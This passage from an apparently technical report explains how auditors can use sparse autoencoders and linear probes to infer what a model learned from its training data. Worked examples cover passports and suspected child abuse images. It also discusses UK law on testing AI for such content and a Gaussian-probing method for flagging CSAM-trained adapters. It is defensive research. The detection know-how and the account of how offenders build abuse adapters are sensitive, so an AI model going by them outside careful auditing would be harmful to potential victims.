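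Strong activation is a poor guide to which features are worth steering. In one example, which the researchers admit was somewhat cherry-picked, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that most affected the answer. A gradient-based estimate of each feature's effect identified eight of those ten.

### What these searches have found

Templeton and colleagues found features for biological weapons, software backdoors, racial slurs and many famous people, including Margaret Thatcher and Rosalind Franklin. The backdoor feature was also active on pictures of hidden cameras, even though the team had trained the dictionary only on text. They warn against reading much into the existence of such features. A model trained on a large part of the web has to represent crime and deceit to predict text about them.

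To study what the Qwen model had learned about particular pornographic websites, Weng and colleagues asked it for the main function of 20 sites and recorded the activity of three features related to adult content. The features were usually active when the model identified a site as pornographic. The exception was OnlyFans, which the model confidently called an adult site while all three features stayed almost inactive. An auditor who relied on those features would have missed what the model had learned about OnlyFans.

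The researchers did not compare the features with a known body of training data in either case. Mahran and Simbeck (2025) made this comparison on a small scale in *GPT and Prejudice*. They trained a 12-layer language model only on seven works by Jane Austen, about 935,000 tokens, and then trained dictionaries of 3,072 features on its sixth and twelfth layers, with k = 50. To interpret the features, they compiled 318 sentences on 11 themes, such as marriage, duty and class. They labelled a feature with a theme if at least four of its ten most activating sentences belonged to that theme.

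The clearest features were about gender. For one feature in the last layer, all ten sentences came from the "male" group. Other features combined marriage with wealth, as the novels do. Society, class, family and reputation are all prominent in the books but were missing from the top features. Mahran and Simbeck suggest that the model spread these themes over many features. The averages support this for class, since the average feature values in the last layer were very close for sentences about class and sentences about wealth, with a cosine similarity of 0.92.

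Several limitations weaken the study as evidence for auditing. The researchers chose the 11 themes in advance, so the method could not have found a theme they did not expect. The threshold for labeling a feature was also low. If the 11 groups were equal in size, a feature whose top ten sentences were random would still get a label about one time in ten. Chance cannot explain a feature whose top ten sentences all share a theme, but it might explain some of the weaker features. The study also had no comparison model trained on other novels, many of which would probably yield features for men, women and marriage too. Mahran and Simbeck think class showed up weakly because Austen treats it as an unspoken background to money. Someone who had not read the books might have concluded from the features that they were not about class at all.

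### Discovering concepts and detecting them

Interest in SAEs cooled in 2025 after two large evaluations, which *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on dictionary features did no better than classifiers built directly on activations across 113 tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that several simpler methods beat SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

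Peng and colleagues argue that these tests measured the wrong thing. In both, the researcher named the concept beforehand, which puts an SAE at a disadvantage because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. They think SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts the researcher doesn't already know. For example, to find out what makes people click on a headline, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings of headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks and turned their labels into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses reached statistical significance than those from topic models or from asking a language model.

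The same approach works on training data. In another study that Peng and colleagues describe, Movva and colleagues examined human ratings of chatbot answers, which developers use for fine-tuning. They looked for features that predicted which answer a rater would prefer, and found that raters often preferred toxic answers, which a developer might not have thought to check for. Other researchers have used features to compare the outputs of two models, or to group and retrieve texts by tone or style of reasoning. Ordinary embeddings tend to capture these qualities less clearly than topic.

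In most of this work, the SAE is trained on a separate model used only to analyze the data, as CLIP was in Thiel's search. To learn what an image generator absorbed, the auditor needs a dictionary trained on the generator's own activations.

Peng and colleagues' distinction between known and unknown concepts seems right, and it suggests using probes to look for content an auditor can name in advance, such as passports, and dictionaries to find content the auditor didn't expect. They concede that SAEs have lately done better on known concepts too. Their case also depends on checking each discovery afterwards. A feature may be unreliable, but once a researcher has used it to find a concept, they can count how often that concept occurs in the texts. An auditor without the training data can check a discovery against the model's behaviour but cannot check whether the content was in the data.

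### Why a missing feature proves little

Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. To find out why, they took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked whether having a feature depended on how often the concept's name occurred in text. Frequent names nearly always had a feature, and rare names usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features, which are those that are ever active in a large sample. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, but only about 12 million were live.

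For content as rare as the suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, about 1 in 1.8 million, this rule implies a dictionary with nearly 2 million live features. The dictionary's training images must also include enough examples of that content. A random sample of 100 million images would contain about 55, while a random sample of 1 million would contain 0.56 on average and none 57% of the time.

Even 55 cases may be too few. They are 0.00006% of the images, so a dictionary that reconstructed all of them badly would have almost the same average loss as one that reconstructed them well. The rule also comes from single words in text, which look the same each time they occur, while photographs of one kind of scene vary. Abuse images pose a more basic problem because hardly anyone can lawfully train a dictionary on them, so the number of cases would be zero unless a filter missed some. A dictionary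 trained on lawful images might still have features that respond to such content, as the text-trained features responded to pictures, but auditors could not rely on this.

A private document is even rarer. If one person's passport occurs once among CommonPool's 12.8 billion images, then by the same rule a dictionary would need about 12.8 billion live features to have one for it, roughly a thousand times as many as Templeton and colleagues had. Dictionary features could help show whether the generator represents passports as a kind of image, but they will almost never reveal whose passports were in the data.

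An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that SAEs may miss even more than the rule predicts. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of SAE with exactly the right number of features. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, which would normally be considered decent. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, a plain top-k SAE, recovered 43%. The rarest directions were active about once in 316,000 samples, more than five times as often as suspected abuse images occur in LAION-5B.

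An auditor can make a dictionary more likely to have features for the content they are looking for by choosing its training data. Weng and colleagues trained theirs on questions and answers about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism, which is partly why they found so many features in those areas. An auditor could likewise add thousands of specimen passports. But this works only for content the auditor already suspects, and it loses much of the advantage that Peng and colleagues claim for SAEs.

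Common concepts can also be missing, because an SAE may divide them up differently from how a person would. In feature splitting, one concept is spread over several narrower features. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. In absorption, a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one activates instead, as when a "mathematics" feature doesn't activate on algebra. In the passport example above, the scan contains plenty of printed text, but the "printed text" feature is zero because "passport page" reconstructs the scan on its own. An auditor who used the text feature to find documents would miss the passports. The example also shows composition, where concepts that often occur together, here text and a portrait, merge into one feature.

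A feature's label doesn't reveal these gaps because it is based on inputs that activated the feature, not on similar inputs that didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's most activating examples, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with very good label scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation was not the cause, since human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, and gave 83% of actual examples the same rating.

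About 6% of well-labelled features missed at least half of what they appeared to detect. That rate would be tolerable if it held for all features, but Tian and colleagues could test only those that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens. In the largest dictionaries, this threshold and a second filter excluded 79% of features, so the tests left out the rare features that an audit would depend on most. They also noticed that automatic labels were sometimes too general. When they added the labels to the instructions for writing new texts, fewer of the texts activated the feature.

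Larger dictionaries can represent rarer concepts, but their features tend to be less reliable. Average sensitivity fell from 92–94% in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 85–87% in those with a million. An auditor who finds no passport feature should therefore first check that the dictionary has features for harmless content of similar rarity, then test groups of related features together.

### Why a feature proves less than it seems

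Finding a feature labelled "passport page" does not show that the generator learned about passports from its training data. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size and trained SAEs on the activations. Although these randomized models had learned nothing, the labels of their features in many cases scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially for the larger models.

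One possible reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. If the word "passport" always enters the network as the same vector, it will leave a recognisable pattern in the activations that an SAE can find. When Heap and colleagues instead gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

In the trained models, however, features became more abstract in later layers and less tied to particular tokens, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A feature that is active on the word "passport" is therefore weak evidence of learning, and much better evidence would be a feature that is active on passports in several languages and in pictures. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passes this test, since it responded to Wikipedia's opening sentence about the bridge in languages from Greek to Vietnamese.

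Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they did the same with the encoder's weights. In a third, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts. They did slightly better than normal SAEs at making targeted changes to the model's answers.

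Ordinary features may still be meaningful despite this result. The third version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part 0.6 times its length. But the usual scores are clearly not enough to validate a dictionary. Auditors who report them should also report the scores of a partly random dictionary for comparison.

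In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that trained dictionaries capture human concepts in images. They used photographs in which people had already marked what was present, such as a bird's striped belly or an umbrella in a street scene. For each concept, they searched for up to three features that together were active on the images containing that concept. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. Allowing several features per concept gave better matches than allowing only one, as expected from feature splitting.

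A match could still be a coincidence of the dataset. For instance, if striped birds mostly sit on branches, a feature matched to "striped" could be detecting branches. So the researchers used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in only one way, such as whether a bird's breast was plain or spotted, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. Their score is the average change when a concept is added minus the average change when it is removed. If the features for "spotted" switch on in 60% of the pairs and those for "plain" switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

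Trained SAEs clearly beat untrained ones on both tests, and the untrained ones scored close to zero on the edited pairs. Three older measures did not reliably distinguish trained from untrained SAEs, and one of them rated the untrained SAE higher. But the trained dictionaries performed much worse than classifiers trained on the annotations. Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. The largest dictionary had only 4,096 features, and the concepts were common ones that people had already named, so the results provide little evidence about rare content.

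The auditor of the image generator could also use edited pairs to check a feature's label. If a feature labeled "passport" is active on a photo of a desk with an open passport, it should switch off when someone edits the photo to replace the passport with a blank notebook. If it stays active, the label is wrong.

Passing that test would show that the generator distinguishes passports from similar objects but, as with any capability, it would not show that the generator was trained on real ones. The link between how common a concept is and whether it gets a feature doesn't settle the question either. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text similar to the model's own training data, so they could not tell whether a concept needed to be common in the model's data or only in the dictionary's. If the auditor adds thousands of specimen passports to the dictionary's data, a passport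 feature may appear mainly because of them. Running the same images through a similar generator never trained on passports would help separate the two explanations, but such a generator rarely exists for models trained on the open web.

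## Testing for a named kind of content with probes

If the suspect content has a name, the auditor can train a probe to detect it in the model's activations, without needing a dictionary. Probes take little compute to train and are often very accurate. Their results are harder to interpret, because a probe for passports can work well on a model whose training data contained no passports.

### How to train and test a probe

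The auditor collects labelled examples, say 1,000 specimen passports and 1,000 other pictures, including similar-looking documents such as library cards and printed forms. They run each picture through the model and record the activation h at one layer. For an image generator, they can add noise to the picture, run one denoising step and average the layer's activations across the image. A language model computes an activation for every token, so the auditor has to choose one, often the last, or combine several.

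The usual probe is a logistic regression:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that the picture shows a passport, w is a vector with one weight for each entry of h, and b is an offset. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where y is 1 for passports and 0 for everything else. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights so that the probe doesn't fit accidents of the sample. The weight vector is a direction in activation space, and the probe's output depends only on how far h extends along it.

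Suppose training gives w = (1.2, 1.6) and b = −5. The passport scan from the dictionary example, with activation (3, 4), gets w·h + b = 5, so p is 0.993. A library card with activation (3, 1) gets 0.2, so p is 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, while a threshold of 0.9 flags only the passport scan. The auditor chooses the threshold on one set of held-out examples and measures precision and recall on another.

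Examples held back for testing a probe usually come from the same sources as its training examples and share their quirks. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. They noticed that only the harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text, which they describe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. A probe trained on passports from government websites might likewise respond to the word "specimen" printed on them.

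The auditor should therefore also test the probe on shifted data, such as phone photos of passports on a hotel desk. Some probes do very well on such tests. After cleaning up the formatting, Smith and colleagues trained a probe on 4,046 prompts and tested it on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) that did not occur in the training set, but the probe's AUROC was still 0.999.

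### Sorting a dataset or studying a model

An auditor who only wants to sort a dataset can take activations from any convenient model and judge the probe by its precision and recall alone. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a commercial case in which Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove personal details from messages to its AI agents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, and trained probes to flag names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. The best probe had an F1 score of 96%, while the same Llama model scored only 51% when prompted to find the details itself. This suggests that activations can contain information that prompting doesn't elicit. The result doesn't show whose personal details were in Llama's training data, but Rakuten didn't need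 that information to filter its messages.

An auditor who wants to know what the image generator absorbed must probe the generator's own activations, and must also explain why the probe works. One possible explanation is that the auditor supplied the concept by labelling the examples. Suppose the generator has directions for printed text, portraits and national emblems, but its training data contained no passports. Activations for passport images extend far along all three directions, so a probe trained on labelled examples gives each direction some weight and learns to recognise passports. Smith and colleagues suspect that the probe for harmful intent may similarly have combined many other concepts.

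More flexible probes make the problem worse. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough examples can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input.

### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang proposed checking how well the same type of probe learns an arbitrary control task. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which tag.

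A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's slightly higher accuracy on the real tags was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

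For passports, the auditor could take 40 kinds of paper document, such as receipts, tickets and diplomas, label a random half of the kinds "yes" and test the probe on new pictures of the same kinds. The random labels have to be assigned to kinds of document because no probe could beat chance on new pictures if every picture had its own random label. If the probe learns this arbitrary grouping as well as it learns passports, its success with passports shows little more than that the activations distinguish kinds of document.

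A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), success rates differed by position in the chain of reasoning, so the probes might have been detecting only an activation's position. The paper compares them with control probes trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat the controls by 0.28 AUROC on average. An auditor could similarly shuffle passport labels among pictures from the same website to rule out a probe that only recognises the source.

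Critics have questioned how much a selectivity score means. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that pure memorisation is the best strategy for the control task, unlike in real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the model had random weights, so the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Selectivity therefore seems most useful for choosing between probes on the same activations. It also can't show where the information came from, since a highly selective passport probe could still be combining text, portraits and emblems.

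### Comparing with another model

Running the same probe on an untrained network tests whether the probe's result depends on the model's training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on a language model with random weights still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Probes, like dictionaries, can pick up information about the input that a random network passes on.

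Probes can score very high even on untrained models. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's context layers with untrained ones, a linear probe still got 96.3% of the part-of-speech tags right, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more. It was 20.6 points for the untrained layers and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained layers relied more on recognising individual words. Recent models show clearer gaps. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tests a related method that finds concepts in the raw entries of activations. The method scored 0.61 on a random version of Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.80 on the trained one, with similar gaps for two other models.

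If the passport probe does much better on the trained generator than on a random copy, training helped. But training on holiday photos and printed posters might have helped just as much as training on passports. To tell which helped, the auditor needs a similar model known to have been trained without passports. If the probe does equally well on both models, its success is no evidence that the audited generator absorbed passports. If it does clearly better on the audited generator, that is evidence that it did, provided the two models differ in little else. Such a pair is hard to get, because a filter that removes passports probably removes other documents too. Similarly, in Creţu and colleagues' experiment, filtering out children also made the models' images of playgrounds worse.

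*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparing against partly trained versions of the same model. This is cheaper for developers, who often save such versions during training. If passports entered the data in one late batch, the developer could train a probe on each of the versions saved just before and just after it. If probe performance improved much more over that interval than over neighbouring ones, that would point to the batch, though not necessarily to the passports in it.

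### Removing the probe's direction

A probe may also detect information that the model never uses. To test this, a researcher can remove the probe's direction from the activations while the model runs. If u = w/‖w‖ is the direction scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (u·h)u

which no longer extends along u at all. If the generator then fails to draw passports but still draws library cards, its output depends on that direction.

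Removing the direction a probe finds sometimes affects a model's performance no more than removing a random direction. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found this in models that solve Sudoku and mazes, where removing the directions found by accurate probes changed performance only slightly.

A weak effect can also mean that the removal failed. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers removed a direction for a yes-or-no fact from a language model, but a new probe could still recover the fact perfectly from what remained. They concluded that unchanged behaviour is evidence only if the information is gone. *Refit the Probe* (2026) likewise says in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". An auditor should train a new probe after each removal and compare the removal's effect with that of removing random directions.

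A strong effect can also be misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model did not normally use. Even a clean intervention would only show that the generator uses the direction when it draws passports. That is evidence that it can draw them, but not that its training data contained them.

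### Probes compared with dictionary features

A probe can take the values of dictionary features as its input instead of raw activations. Researchers hoped that these "SAE probes" would need fewer training examples and be more accurate on data that differs from those examples, because each feature should represent a meaningful concept.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each task they trained five ordinary types of classifier, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and kept whichever scored best on validation data. They then added SAE probes, each using 16 or 128 features, to the candidates. An SAE probe scored best on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, with only 5% positive examples,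 or with up to half the labels flipped.

On eight shifted datasets, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in a French translation, because the feature was tied to the English words.

Smith and colleagues had similar results with harmful requests. Probes using a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on shifted data. Part of the reason is that SAEs lose information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had an AUROC 0.048 lower on the shifted data than one trained on the original activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reproduces the gap with artificial activations whose true features are known. Linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE.

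Other researchers have reported better results for SAEs, partly because they compared them with weaker probes. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers built on SAE features beat ordinary probes at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks, but the feature classifiers used every token while the ordinary probes used only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks when they alone used every token, but on only 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two studies also differ in other ways, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

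Goodfire's result on detecting personal data is harder to dismiss. To protect privacy, Goodfire trained its probes only on invented messages and tested them on real ones from Rakuten's users. SAE probes found more of the real personal details than any other probes, including ones that combined information from many tokens. Goodfire's possible explanations include a larger shift between training and test data, a smaller dictionary and the large share of Japanese text. On English text alone, the SAE probes had no advantage. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did at least as well as the SAE probes.

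Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objects to treating the DeepMind experiment as a test of SAEs, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better. Marks argues that a fairer test would let a person read the labels and discard irrelevant features. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it still counts against SAEs if they do it worse than a simple probe.

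Two papers from 2026 defend dictionary methods in other ways. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes also fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations, and recommends calculating the feature values for each input separately instead of using an SAE's encoder. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that SAEs could steer a model nearly as well as a LoRA adapter if researchers used labelled data to choose the features, although plain prompting worked better. Neither paper overturns the results on detection. To test for a named kind of content, an auditor should start with a linear probe on the original activations, and add an SAE probe if the training examples have to be artificial, as they might be for passports.

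Dictionary features can still help the auditor check the labels. Smith and colleagues discovered the question-mark problem by looking at which features best separated their two sets. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the dataset's labels were mislabelled. They later got similar results by inspecting the examples on which an ordinary probe scored highest or disagreed with the labels, so even for checking labels, an SAE may only save time.

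### What happens when the content is rare

Suppose an organisation that may lawfully handle abuse images trains a probe for them and runs it on all 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B. Suppose also that the 3,226 suspected entries from Thiel's audit are the only abuse images in the dataset. The probe has a sensitivity (recall) of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, meaning it leaves 99.9% of other images unflagged.

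- True flags: 0.9 × 3,226 ≈ 2,900
- False flags: 0.001 × 5.85 billion ≈ 5.85 million
- Precision: 2,900/(2,900 + 5,850,000) ≈ 0.05%

Only about one flagged image in 2,000 actually shows abuse. A flag multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.001 = 900, but the odds started at about 1 in 1.8 million. If the dataset had five times as many abuse images, the upper end of Thiel's guess, precision would still be only about 0.25%. A probe with the same error rates would reach about 5% precision on legible résumés, which made up about 1 in 16,000 entries in Hong and colleagues' sample.

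If the probe detects 90% of the real cases, half its flags will be correct only if it wrongly flags no more than about 1 image in 2 million. Ordinary test sets are far too small to show a false positive rate that low. If a probe wrongly flags none of n negative examples, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. Even if all 3,850 prompts in Smith and colleagues' shifted test had been harmless and the probe had flagged none, that upper bound would be about 1 in 1,300.

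The auditor therefore needs a second stage to check the flagged images. If that stage keeps 90% of the real cases, about 2,600 remain, and precision depends on how many of the 5.85 million false flags it also keeps.

| Share of false flags that pass the second stage | False flags left | Final precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58,500 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 5,850 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 585 | 82% |
| 0.001% | about 60 | 98% |

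To reach 90% precision, the second stage must reject all but about 1 in 20,000 false flags. The auditor has to measure this rate on flagged images, because they are harder to classify than average. Many will show lawful nudity or clothed children, and a second classifier trained on similar examples will probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes.

Hash matching with a strict threshold can reject nearly all of the probe's false positives. The probe would also make hash matching much faster. At PhotoDNA's default speed, checking only the 5.85 million images the probe flags would take about two weeks, while checking the full dataset would take 37 years. But hash matching also rejects every abuse image that nobody has catalogued, and an auditor needs a probe most for finding those images. Loosening the threshold doesn't solve this and can produce huge numbers of false matches, as Amazon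 found.

Only people with legal authority can confirm the uncatalogued images. At ten seconds each, reviewing 5.85 million images would take about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly confirmed one false flag in 1,000, the wrong confirmations would outnumber the real cases by about two to one, so a second reviewer would have to check every image the first confirmed.

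Raising the probe's threshold leaves reviewers fewer images to check but misses more real cases. Suppose that at a higher threshold the probe finds only half of the 3,226 real cases, or about 1,600, but wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 other images. Reviewers would then have about 60,000 images to check, or roughly 170 hours of work. This threshold would work well for an auditor who only has to establish that abuse images are present, because a few confirmed ones are enough. A developer who wants to clean the dataset could not use it, because half of the abuse images would stay in the training data.

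## Checking fine-tuned models for harmful training content without generating it

An auditor can test whether an image generator can produce a passport image by prompting it for one, but prompting it for CSAM may be a crime, even if nobody looks at the result. In 2026, two research teams published methods that avoid this problem by examining a fine-tuned model without generating any images. Both methods look at adapters, the small sets of weights added to an existing generator to specialise it, and try to infer what kind of images an adapter's maker trained it on.

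Developers of base models collect abuse images by accident when they scrape the web, and the images make up a tiny share of the data, but someone who makes an adapter usually chooses the images. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train ordinary models on large amounts of abuse imagery, or on pictures of one child, and sell the results. It mentions a web page that linked to models made in the likeness of 128 named victims.

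### Why auditors cannot simply test the output

According to Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation without Generation*, attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, regardless of the person's intent or whether the attempt succeeds. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, describes a divide between American and British law on such images, so an auditor who works in both countries needs legal advice on each.

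According to the factsheet, creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse images is already illegal in Britain. This applies to safety testers too. A minister told the House of Lords that developers and public safety organisations "face significant legal jeopardy from testing" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

Parliament has since passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence can cover investigating whether someone made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, and testing whether a tool can create it. Prohibited material includes child abuse images, extreme pornography and some intimate images. The regulations may set conditions and fees, and make it a crime to breach the conditions. In *New law to tackle AI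 child abuse images at source*, the government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

Under section 111, a tester has this defence only if regulations provide it and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. Anyone else who generates an abuse image to test a model still risks prosecution.

The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, an auditor who downloads a suspect adapter may need a defence even without running it, so methods that generate nothing remove the legal risk of making images but not the risk of possessing the tool. The Act provides a defence for people who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, which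 might cover screening. The testing regulations can also cover possession.

A platform that hosts users' files has separate protection if it did not know what a file was and removes the file promptly after finding out. It seems unclear whether a flag from an automatic detector would count as knowing.

### Gaussian probing

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, presented a method they call Gaussian probing at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The method tests only whether someone fine-tuned the adapter directly on images of a given harmful kind. It does not cover harmful abilities that arise in other ways.

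Generators such as Stable Diffusion do not denoise pixels directly. They denoise a compressed version of the picture, called a latent state, and a decoder then turns the finished latent state into an image. Gaussian probing uses the denoising part and leaves out the decoder:

1. Load the adapter into its base model.
2. Fill a latent state with random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and run the denoising steps without a prompt.
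3. Record the activation at a chosen layer at each step.
4. Repeat from many random starting points and average all the recorded activations.
5. Give the average to a linear classifier trained on adapters of known kinds.

For an adapter Δ, the average is

Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

where νⱼ is the j-th of m random starts and Hₜ is the activation at step t of T. In most experiments m was 1,024 and T was 30, so each adapter's average combined 30,720 activations.

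Averaging matters because a single run depends heavily on its random start. Suppose one entry of the activation averages 2.0 with no adapter and 2.5 with an adapter for postage stamps, but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. One run could not reveal this shift of 0.5, but the average of 1,024 runs has a standard error of 1/√1,024, or about 0.03, which is small enough to make the shift obvious.

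Random noise is a natural input because the generator starts from it whenever it makes a picture, and using it means the auditor doesn't have to guess what an offender would type. Suriyakumar and colleagues use an approximation to explain the method's advantage over inspecting raw weights. If an adapter changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the activation changes by about JΔ, where J measures how sensitive the activation is to each weight. Weight changes that barely affect the model's computation therefore contribute little to the audit's result.

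Some related methods optimise their inputs to separate the classes as sharply as possible. The team avoided this for legal reasons, because optimised inputs might lead a model to generate abuse images, and searching for such inputs might count as intent to generate those images.

### How the team got lawful test cases

A classifier needs adapters whose training content is known. For a controlled experiment, the team made about 1,000 adapters from harmless pictures and 1,000 from adult pornography, after using Thorn's software to remove suspected CSAM from the source images. They randomized settings such as the learning rate so that the classifier could not rely on them to distinguish the two groups.

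The researchers tested their method on existing CSAM adapters held by authorised organisations, without making any themselves or possessing the adapters or the images used to train them. There were 18 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for the larger SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev, a more recent generator. The researchers deliberately do not disclose where the adapters came from or how they were verified, which makes the adapters harder for offenders to find but also prevents outsiders from checking the labels.

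### What Gaussian probing detected

In the controlled experiment, Gaussian probing and a classifier using compressed raw weights both separated pornographic from harmless adapters almost perfectly. On adapters made from image collections that the classifier had not seen, the raw-weight classifier did better for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and Gaussian probing did better for SDXL.

Classifiers using raw weights did better on unseen collections, but Suriyakumar and colleagues prefer Gaussian probing because the raw-weight classifiers could also tell two harmless collections apart. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, Gaussian probing mostly could not, which suggests that it responds to the type of content and not to quirks of a collection. This concern is reasonable, but it does not fully explain why raw weights did better, because those quirks should have helped little on unseen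 collections.

Adapters from CivitAI, a platform for sharing image models, provide stronger evidence. The pornographic adapters in the sample had a higher median learning rate and median rank (the inner dimension of B and A) than the harmless ones, so their updates were probably larger. A classifier given only the size of each layer's update did about as well as one using raw weights. On test adapters where size did not help predict the label, the AUROC for raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the AUROC for Gaussian probing rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943.

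For the main test, the team combined the CSAM adapters with about 1,000 others from CivitAI and trained a classifier to sort them into harmless, adult and CSAM. It identified every CSAM adapter for all three generators. For the two Stable Diffusion models, it wrongly classed under 1% of harmless adapters as CSAM. For FLUX.1-dev, where computing and security constraints limited the team to four random starts, it classed 4.2% of harmless adapters and 1.9% of adult ones as CSAM. Some of those adult adapters may have been trained on abuse images, but the team could not tell.

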